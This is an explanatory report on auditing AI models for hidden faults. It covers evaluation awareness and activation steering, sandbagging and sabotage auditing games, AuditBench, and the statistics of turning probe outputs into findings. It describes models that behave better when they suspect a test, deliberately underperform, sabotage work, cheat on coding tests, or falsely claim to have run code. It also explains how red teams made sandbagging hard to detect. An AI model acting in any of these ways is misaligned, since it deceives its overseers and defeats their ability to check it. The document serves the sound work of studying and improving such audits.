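Later models seem to be more aware that they are being tested. Anthropic reported significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and described the awareness of Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always stated. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator model with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the interpretability readings connect the awareness to a particular choice the model made, which is a stricter standard than a mention of testing.

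### Steering and ablation

To suppress awareness, researchers first need a direction for it, which they calculate as for a simple probe, from pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether the situation is a test. Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the model's activations while it runs:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the old activation, *v* the direction and α the strength. A positive strength amplifies the concept and a negative one suppresses it. Ablation instead subtracts whatever amount of the direction the activation already contains. If *v* has length 1, the formula is:

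*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

The term *h* · *v* is the score that a probe with direction *v* would give. If *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5, 5) has a component of 7 along it. Steering with a strength of −2 changes the activation to (3.8, 3.4) and lowers the component to 5, while ablation changes the activation to (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the component to 0. The activation (1, 0) has a component of only 0.6, so the same steering lowers the component to −1.4, while ablation still lowers it to 0.

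Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, so it can leave too much of a concept in some activations and overshoot in others. Ablation avoids this by setting each activation's component along the concept's direction to zero, but zero is not necessarily a normal value. If that component averaged 3 in real conversations, ablation would put the model in a state it rarely or never reaches in use.

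The strength of steering is also a compromise. In the experiments below, Anthropic used a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 equals the average length of an activation in the model's middle layer. This was roughly the most it could apply before the model began to produce degenerate text.

### What happened when Anthropic suppressed awareness

Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 with four directions. The first came from two nearly identical sentences, one describing the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation and the other describing it as having a conversation. Two came from a larger set of prompts about evaluation, and the last contrasted fictional scenarios with real ones. For comparison, the researchers also steered with directions from irrelevant sentence pairs, such as one sentence about a train arriving at a station and another about a train leaving it.

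Only the first direction made much difference. Suppressing it made Opus 4.6 mention testing less often and misbehave moderately more in the behavioural audit. The largest increases were in helping users with harmful requests and obeying harmful system prompts. Self-preservation, power-seeking and unprompted deception rose less. The steered model misbehaved more than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but less than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5.

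Misbehaviour stayed near zero in three staged tests that gave the model an opportunity to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or blackmail an engineer. This is weaker evidence of good character than it appears, because the model often still seemed to recognise that it was being tested, even though it had nearly stopped saying so. An activation oracle applied to the blackmail transcripts showed that steering had reduced this unstated awareness, but the remaining rate was still fairly high. The experiment therefore didn't show how the model would behave if it didn't recognise the test.

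Anthropic repeated the procedure on an early version of Mythos Preview with three new directions, which represented being in a test, having one's outputs monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Suppressing any of them moderately increased misbehaviour. Cooperation with misuse again rose most, while deception and obedience to harmful system prompts rose less. Even after steering, no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the steered model still misbehaved less than an unsteered Opus 4.6.

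Evidence on later models is thinner. The section on model internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes no suppression experiment. An investigator model used a natural language autoencoder to examine transcripts that monitoring had already flagged. In some, Claude treated the situation as a test without saying so and behaved well. In others, it treated the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action. Awareness of being tested can therefore make behaviour worse as well as better, and suppressing it might make some models look safer. cheema complains that the card for Mythos 5.2 measures awareness at length but gives little or no estimate of whether awareness improves or worsens the model's behaviour, or by how much.

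### Changing the text instead

Auditors can also alter evaluation awareness without editing the activations. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of o3, an OpenAI model, and measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to its task. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in an evaluation, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

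The starting rates probably differ because the transcripts differ, since researchers can only remove awareness where the model has expressed it. If so, removal brought the first group almost exactly to the level of the second. Insertion closed only about half of the gap, perhaps because a suspicion influences a model less when it does not follow from the model's own reasoning. Disruption alone would not easily explain why the two edits pushed behaviour in opposite directions.

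Even after a sentence about testing is deleted, the clues that made the model suspicious remain in the prompt, and the model may still represent them internally. The 11-point rise therefore measures the effect of stated awareness, and the effect of all awareness could be larger. A useful control would remove an unrelated passage of the same length from each transcript. This experiment requires an interface that lets the auditor edit raw reasoning. Ordinary black-box access does not offer this, and Apollo Research wants developers to provide it.

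A cruder version needs only a prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude models in a coding environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, and added a line telling them the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative. They come from a couple of days' work, and peralice chose this prompt because it had been the most informative in an earlier experiment. The added line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. An auditor could check this with a line that asks for good behaviour without mentioning a benchmark.

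### Hidden tendency or damage

If a model misbehaves more after steering, the steering may have removed its reason to hide a tendency it already had. Or the steering may have damaged the model, making it behave worse even though it had hidden nothing. A third possibility is that the steered direction represents more than its label suggests. Prompts about tests often involve trickery, so a direction labeled "this is a test" may also represent "this person is trying to manipulate me", and suppressing it could make the model easier to manipulate.

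The invented audit of the customer-service assistant used random directions of equal size as a control, to check whether the behavior changed only because the intervention damaged the model. But a random direction may disturb the model less than a meaningful direction of the same length, because it mostly points along directions that the model hardly uses. Anthropic's irrelevant sentence pairs are a better control because they represent real differences in meaning.

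The number of controls also matters. If an auditor compares one awareness direction with 19 control directions, and awareness has no special effect, its direction will still have the largest effect about one time in 20. An auditor who tries four awareness directions and reports the strongest, as happened with Opus 4.6, should compare it with the strongest direction from each of several groups of four controls. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's result, because stated awareness fell at the same time and a similar pattern appeared in Mythos Preview.

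Steering is unlikely to have damaged Opus 4.6 broadly, because broad damage should also affect tasks unrelated to testing. The model answered questions about laboratory biology as accurately under steering as without it, and its scores for sycophancy and for helping to deceive users stayed near zero. Its misbehaviour rose mainly in particular areas.

None of these controls rules out the gullibility explanation. Anthropic itself raises a version of it, suggesting that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a situation is a test, and that it would do the same with real users. The results fit this well, because the behaviour that increased most was cooperation with people who had harmful aims. To separate the two explanations, an auditor could show the steered model a set of requests and ask it which are harmful. If it is worse at recognising harmful requests than before,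 the steering has impaired its judgement. If it recognises them as well as before but now helps with them, a hidden willingness to do so becomes much more plausible.

Another approach is to make the scenarios more realistic without changing the model. If the same misbehaviour then becomes more common, that is stronger evidence of a tendency that earlier tests had missed, because nothing has disturbed the model's activations. Until someone does such checks, Anthropic's experiments support only the conclusion that some of these models' refusals depend on an internal direction related to testing, and that ordinary audits may understate how readily the models would assist misuse.

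### Fine-tuning as a test

Steering lasts only as long as the auditor applies it, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Auditors use fine-tuning for elicitation, which means bringing out abilities or behaviour that a model does not readily show. One common form produces a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In another, auditors train the model on correct answers to a few problems of the kind they want to test, then measure its score on new ones.

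Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 show why this is necessary. The company compared snapshots of the model from different stages of training and looked for tasks on which it had become clearly worse, which could be a sign of sandbagging. It flagged a task if the 30th-percentile result for an earlier snapshot beat the 70th-percentile result for a later one. Eight of about 200 tasks met this condition. On three of them, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the later snapshots refused to answer, while the helpful-only version did not refuse and scored highly. An auditor with only the released model might have concluded from its low scores on these tasks that it lacked the knowledge.

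Three of the other five drops had ordinary causes, such as test scores already close to the maximum. Anthropic could not fully explain the remaining two, although a brief investigation suggested harmless variation. It also concedes that this kind of check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentioned.

Fine-tuning can teach a model an ability as well as reveal one it already had. If a model's score on hard chemistry questions jumps from 30% to 80% after training on 50 solved examples, it probably knew the chemistry already, since 50 examples can hardly teach the subject. After 50,000 examples, the model could have learned the chemistry from the training. To check, the auditor can train a comparable model known to lack the ability on the same examples. If its score jumps too, the model is learning the ability from the examples. If the audited model's score doesn't change,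 it may lack the ability, or the training may have been too weak to bring it out. Auditors have tried the method on models deliberately trained to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, where they already know the model has the ability.

Apollo Research argues that helpful-only versions of a model could reveal deceptive or power-seeking tendencies that safety training has suppressed without removing. Customers don't use the helpful-only version, though, so bad behaviour in it shows what remains possible rather than what the released model will do. The result is most directly relevant when outsiders can obtain the weights and repeat the fine-tuning themselves.

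### Comparing a model before and after training

In model diffing, an auditor compares two versions of a model to find what changed between them, without having to guess the fault in advance. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran several snapshots of the model on the same prompts and inspected the sparse autoencoder features whose activity had changed most. Features for factual accuracy and uncertainty had become stronger in honesty tests. Features related to AI in science fiction had become weaker in tests such as the blackmail scenario, which suggests that the model associated those scenarios less with fiction. Anthropic found nothing especially worrying, whereas the same analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a large increase in evaluation awareness.

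A much simpler comparison subtracts the original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned version. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues did this for the first few tokens of unrelated text. When they added the difference to the model's activations, it wrote text resembling the fine-tuning data. This trace largely disappeared when they mixed ordinary text into the data, so it was probably a product of very narrow training. A fault that arises during a developer's broad training may therefore be much harder to find this way than one that researchers plant with a small, uniform set of documents.

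An auditor may not need access to internals for a first comparison of two versions of a model. Kempf and colleagues, in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), found that a language model that compares the two versions' replies can do about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. The auditor can start with the replies and examine activations only for differences that the replies do not explain.

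## How often audits find faults planted on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real AI model, so nobody can tell what share of them an audit has found. To measure this, researchers train a known fault into a model and check whether an auditor who does not know what it is can find it. They call the altered model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study, and the exercise an auditing game. Success rates in these games range from 0% to 100%, depending heavily on the fault, how the researchers planted it and who the auditor is.

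In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that graded it during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) cites this result but points out that such games need people with time to spare, and that a team cannot play again once it knows the answer. An AI agent can play as often as the researchers like, because each run starts afresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent of this kind that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *AuditBench* is a much larger test.

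### AuditBench

The benchmark consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. One version subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

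Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4 that describe the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models admitted their behaviour when asked, which would have made the game too easy. The researchers therefore had another AI model coax out confessions, rewrote the replies to remove the admissions, and trained the models on the rewritten versions using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model only on the replies it should give. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and its models confessed less often. The researchers combined each of the 14 behaviours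 with two ways of planting it and two ways of training against confession, which produced 56 models.

The auditor is an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the audited model and set its system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another language model then checks whether any guess is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each audited model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

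| What the agent had besides chat | Access | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the automation | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
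| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools all get a model to write something other than a normal reply. In text completion, the auditor supplies text without chat formatting and the model continues it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the reply and the model finishes it. An ordinary chat window offers none of these, although they require no access to activations or weights. In the automated versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent receives all the results. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than chat, so nearly all of the gain came from generating prompts in bulk.

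The gain was also concentrated in the models trained on documents. Automated text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on those with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. The implied average for the models trained on conversations is about 31%. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault will readily generate another, but a developer's ordinary training is unlikely to include such documents.

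The white-box tools were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On document-trained models with SFT, they raised the success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with SFT, they made almost no difference. With KTO, they lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained models. Conversation-trained models with KTO were the hardest to audit. Nine of the 12 tools did worse on them than chat alone, and none improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

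Reading internals helped the agent find one planted behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On a document-trained model with SFT, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The active features included some for AI governance and for criticism of government systems, so the agent asked about AI policy until the one-sidedness became obvious. It used the features only as a hint about where to look, and confirmed the behaviour through ordinary questions. The agent succeeded more often with other tools, in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 each with automated prefilling and automated text completion.

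No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers, but automated user sampling helped in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, both with SFT. When asked to write a user's message, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested the model with users from different AI companies and noticed the favouritism.

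The scoring makes these success rates look better than they would in a real audit. The agent gets ten guesses at one planted behaviour, so most of its guesses can be wrong even in a successful run, and somebody would have to investigate all of them. In 42% of runs with the best tool, all ten guesses were wrong. Every AuditBench model also has a planted fault, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model.

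### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

Some AuditBench tools produced accurate evidence about the planted behaviour but did not make the agent more successful at finding it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they traced it through the agent's transcripts.

The agent often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it tended to supply opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose.

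Tools also distracted the agent. Petri, which Anthropic developed, uses one AI model to invent scenarios for another and a third to score the resulting conversations. When the agent could read summaries of 50 such conversations, it questioned the audited model about a third as often as it did without them. In half of those runs, it pursued suspicions taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised otherwise. With the summaries, it found excessive deference to users more often (in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17) but a strong concern for animal welfare less often (37 instead of 60). Steering the audited models towards honesty was even more misleading, because they often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed up those confessions.

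In other cases the agent had the right evidence but failed to identify the fault from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent reported sycophancy instead.

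A more capable investigator might have made those connections. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less help with their tools. But nobody appears to have published a rerun of AuditBench with a stronger investigator. The rates therefore reflect the performance of a small, cheap agent, and the ranking of the tools could change with a stronger one. A stronger agent could write its own varied prompts, which would reduce the automated tools' advantage, and it might find more useful information in a noisy list of features.

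One newer tool avoids interpretation by training the model to report its own fault. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made about 600 altered copies of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours. They trained one set of add-on weights, the adapter, to make each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. The adapter often works on models it was not trained on. With it, the AuditBench agent reached 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. Those figures probably predate a correction to AuditBench's KTO models, so they do not show that the adapter beats the current 58.0%. An auditor would also need hundreds of altered copies of the same model to train the adapter on, and either the model's weights or a developer willing to attach the adapter.

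### Finding a motive behind many habits

An AuditBench model has one behaviour to find, whereas the model in Marks and colleagues' game had dozens, such as adding chocolate to recipes, all with a single motive. When Shenoy and colleagues tested an open copy of that model, it reported 16 of 52 behaviours with their adapter and 2 without it. Even with the adapter, it never reported the motive, which was to please its automated grader.

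Anthropic tested whether natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, could directly reveal the same planted objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. An automated auditor using them uncovered the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data that had planted it. Auditors without the autoencoders succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

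This is the clearest case in which reading activations found something that other methods nearly always missed. But it still failed at least 85% of the time, on what Anthropic calls a toy model of misalignment. An auditor could repeat the search many times, but would then have to pick the right answer from perhaps seven or eight different ones, which the games do not test.

### The sandbagging game

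The UK AI Security Institute ran a game in which the auditors could also wrongly flag harmless models (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately underperformed on some tests. These two answered properly only if the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise the score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test, which let the researchers prove that the ability was still there. A blue team of three or four people received the five models and their test results and had to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

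The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

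The red team trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked unintentional. It also gave the models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, and the blue team mistook some of these for signs of deception. In an earlier practice game, which used simpler models and allowed 40 person-hours, black-box methods mostly worked, although one sandbagger went undetected.

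Probes did better than reading transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But the double negatives also triggered them in harmless models, and the blue team had no reliable way to decide what score was suspicious. The probes and transcripts disagreed, and the team relied too much on the transcripts.

Fine-tuning on one correctly answered question from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It was the blue team's best detection method, and it exposed the sandbagger that the team had missed. However, it also raised the scores of some harmless models, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. Training on examples from other tests did not work reliably, nor did training the models not to refuse.

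This result helps an auditor who only needs to know what a model can do. The auditor can train the model on one or two examples and measure its score afterwards, without determining why the score rose. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a short-term remedy. It is much less useful for determining whether a model was hiding its ability. The positive result also calls for caution, because a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that nobody planted.

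Shenoy and colleagues later applied a version of their adapter to the two sandbaggers. Some kind of sandbagging was reported in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. The difference is a real signal, but an auditor would need a set of comparable models that do not sandbag to recognise it. The researchers also knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues make the same reservation about methods, including sparse autoencoders, that looked promising when they tried them after the game. The main game had two sandbaggers and one blue team, too few to calculate a dependable detection rate.

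### People and agents together

Anthropic had much better results when it tested its own audit in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with inside knowledge of the company and trained three copies to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They also included two harmless models. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the five models, based on some 700 instructions. A researcher who normally takes part in the company's audits had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three trained to sabotage and below 50% for the two harmless ones.

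Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded evidence against the other two, and its notes on individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage. But it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report. Average scores did not help, because even the harmless models in this game misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

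The saboteurs were easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide. In one conversation, a model wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". The game shows that the procedure can catch models that haven't been trained to hide. It also suggests an easy way to improve any audit that uses an automated agent, which is to have a person read the most suspicious transcripts rather than the agent's summary. But reading transcripts also caused some of the sandbagging team's trouble, so this works best for faults that are unmistakable once someone sees them.

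When more capable agents act as auditors, a paragraph of background can change how honest the audited model appears. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with two recent models as auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. They measured how often the audited models cheated on impossible coding tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the auditor could read records of how the audited model had behaved on a related benchmark, the score rose in all four pairings of auditor and audited model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the rise also appeared when the auditor received only the abstract of the paper about that benchmark, so the records themselves contributed little.

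Giving the auditor a real codebase to draw on had the opposite effect. Slater and colleagues saw cheating scores fall in three of four pairings, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Two of the four pairings had started near the minimum score. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) had found that codebases and similar material made audit conversations much harder to tell from real use, without significantly changing the rate of cheating. The results may differ because the two teams used different models and scenarios.

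Nobody planted a fault in these experiments, so they cannot show which score was closest to the truth. However, they show that an auditor can get a high or a low score for the same model without doing anything improper. In one part of the study, GPT-5.6 Sol could not do the job because its provider's safeguards blocked the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk.

### How the planting method changes the result

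On AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for document-trained models with SFT and 22.2% for conversation-trained models with KTO, although the planted behaviours were the same. This 29-point difference is larger than the 22.5-point difference between chat alone and the best tool. A researcher who planted behaviours in only one way could have concluded that white-box tools work or that they do harm, depending on the method.

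In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that planting a behaviour often damages the model, and that the damage affects what tools can find. They want a model organism to show the planted behaviour, keep the original model's general abilities, and produce text and activations that look natural. They argue that earlier researchers concentrated mainly on installing the behaviour.

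Wang and colleagues reexamined 80 small models from an existing collection, each with a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to buy a car. The original researchers had used supervised fine-tuning, and some of their models had lost the ability to explain their decisions. Testing on such models makes black-box questioning look weaker than it is, because an auditor who asks for reasons gets none. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens tended to help an auditor work out the rule more in models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered more.

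They then built their own collection of medical models, each with one of three biases: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor examined 163 such models, three times each. Its success with black-box access had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the bias appeared in a model's written reasoning. All three white-box tools helped expose the racial bias. For the age bias, steering towards honesty lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

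Less damaged models were easier to audit in some cases and harder in others. Among the models with the racial bias, the J-lens, which lists words that an activation makes more likely, revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more of their medical ability. Among the models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those with better chat quality. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the damage caused the differences. But because the correlations run in opposite directions, there is no simple way to convert a detection rate for damaged models into one for healthy models.

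Planting one fault can also add others by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their original KTO models continued past the end of a reply and invented the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the agent transcripts they sampled. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment.

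The software around a game can also give away the answer. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes precautions against this in a game where GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audits models that predict medical outcomes. The researchers add the flaw inside the tool the auditor uses to query each model. An error message could expose this, so the tool hides all file paths and its own code when a query fails. Before the game, the researchers also checked that flawed models answered every query in the same form as clean ones.

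### From planted faults to natural ones

Faults that arise on their own may be harder to find than planted ones. Each of AuditBench's behaviours fits into one sentence, and the researchers trained them in with a narrow set of examples. Such training can leave the readable traces that Minder and colleagues found. In an auditing game, the auditor also knows there is something to find. Even with these advantages, five black-box techniques in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) never detected a planted loyalty unless the auditor knew whom the model served.

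On the other hand, faults that arise in a developer's ordinary training could be easier to find than planted ones, because no red team is working to defeat the auditor. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasons its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its chain of thought, whereas their planted sandbaggers had nothing to reason about. They add that such a model could also adapt to the auditor's methods, which would make it harder to catch. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the fault.

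Some auditing methods have found natural faults. Anthropic's 2025 agents, besides finding planted behaviours, picked up traits of the real Claude 4 models, such as the "spiritual bliss" state that the company had described in its own report on them. The strongest test comes from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their method trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected fault, but lets only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the fault should need fewer changes to show it openly than a model that has to learn it from scratch. The result is a ratio:

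recovered elicitability = score after limited training / score after full training

Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open Chinese model, on examples of a fault, then divided the model's score for that fault by its score after full training. The ratio was 0.64 for claiming to have run code without having done so, and 0.00 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs. Nobody had planted the false claims about code. The researchers' ordinary test prompts did not reveal them, and other researchers had found them only through a very large search for prompts. The method also detected that another open model, Gemma3-27b-it, tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and it distinguished seven models with AuditBench behaviours from the original model they were built on.

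This is encouraging, but the auditor has to suspect a particular fault and write hundreds of examples of it. Kane and colleagues knew which behaviours the models had, and they chose the seven AuditBench models partly because these showed their behaviours clearly. They did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The share of weights trained also matters, because training too few teaches the model nothing and training too many erases the difference. In one of the group's own experiments with planted faults, laziness was so hard to teach that even the model with that fault did not stand out.

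Natural faults also make a biased test because researchers can only use faults that someone has already found, and people mostly find them by looking at outputs. Finding Qwen's false claims about running code took a huge search, but that too was a search through prompts and replies. A test built from such cases will favour black-box methods and leave out faults that never show in ordinary outputs, which are the main reason for examining internals. Planted faults are the only available test of whether audits can find faults of that kind.

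Auditing games are therefore better at showing that a method is weak than at showing that it is strong. If a skilled team flags every harmless model after 160 hours of work, its methods cannot yet support a finding that a real model is sandbagging. But an audit that catches three sabotaging models that made no effort to hide could still miss one that does. AuditBench's 58.0% is how often at least one of ten guesses by a small agent was right about a fault that researchers had trained into an older open model. It is not the chance that an audit will find a fault in a released model. To get a more relevant figure, an auditor would have to plant faults in copies of the model under audit, in several ways, mix in harmless copies, and count false alarms as well as successes.

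## What turns a tool's output into an audit finding

A probe's score or a verbalizer's sentence is only a lead. An audit finding states that a system meets or fails a requirement, with enough evidence for a sceptical reader to check it. Turning a lead into a finding mostly takes ordinary scientific caution, and an auditor has to exercise much of it before seeing the model.

### Settling the test in advance

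An audit claim should be specific enough that a result could contradict it. An example is the claim that the model treats a task as a test, without saying so, in fewer than 1% of 5,000 specified coding tasks. The auditor still has to specify the tool, layer and cut-off used to identify these cases. "Our review of the model's internals raised no concerns" is a poor claim to audit because, without a definition of a concern, no result could contradict it.

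The auditor should fix the probe, layer and cut-off in advance because there are so many possible combinations. Suppose a model is sound, and each combination has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. An auditor who tries 20 independent combinations has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one false alarm. An auditor who wants to please the developer can also keep raising the cut-off until no score exceeds it.

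*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a warning in neuroscience. Researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity, because they had tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that claims about a model's internals need the same statistical safeguards as other causal claims. It also warns that this correction won't be enough. A slight change to the input, or to the random numbers from which training started, can radically change an explanation, and several explanations can fit the same recorded computation.

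In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, the organisers set the standard for success beforehand. To win, the detecting team had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and at 50% or less for every harmless model. A referee also had to rate its evidence at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. The team clearly lost, but if Taylor and colleagues had picked the standard afterwards, they could have pointed to the probes, which indicated deception in one sandbagger, and called the result a partial success.

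A fixed plan is limiting because auditors often discover what to look for only after they start looking. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods, adjust the scope as issues emerge, and define their own metrics instead of validating ones the company has selected. An auditor can combine this freedom with a fixed test by dividing the transcripts in two. The auditor can use any tool on the first half, then write down the resulting suspicion as a precise claim and test it once on the second half.

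### When the fault is rare

Suppose an auditor runs a lie probe on 100,000 transcripts, of which 50 are deceptive. The probe catches 90% of those, or 45. The other 99,950 transcripts are harmless, and the false positive rate determines how many of them the probe flags.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | About 1,000 | 4% |
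| 0.1% | 45 | About 100 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 45 | About 10 | 82% |

The probe in the first row classifies 99% of the transcripts correctly, but 96% of its alarms are false. It may still be useful for choosing which transcripts people should read. At five minutes per transcript, a reviewer would need about 87 hours to go through the alarms in the first row and less than five hours for those in the last. But the auditor cannot report the first row's 1,045 alarms as lies. They aren't even good evidence that the model ever lies, because a model that never lied would produce about 1,000 alarms, and that number typically varies by chance by about 30 in either direction.

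The table makes strict cut-offs look better than they usually are, because it keeps the catch rate at 90% even though a stricter cut-off normally misses more deceptive transcripts. If lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% also lowered the catch rate to 50%, the auditor would get 25 true alarms and 10 false ones, and would miss the other 25 deceptive transcripts.

Auditors also need a lot of harmless material to show that a false positive rate is low. If a probe raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless transcripts, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, the example would have 300 false alarms, and only 13% of all alarms would be correct. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the auditor needs about 30,000 harmless transcripts with no false alarms.

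Some of this material should come from harmless models with odd habits of their own. In the sandbagging game, double negatives set off the probes in harmless models, and transcripts from an ordinary, well-behaved model would not have contained such phrasing. Taylor and colleagues also had to define "harmless", and they required a model to score no more than five percentage points below the model it was made from on every test in the game.

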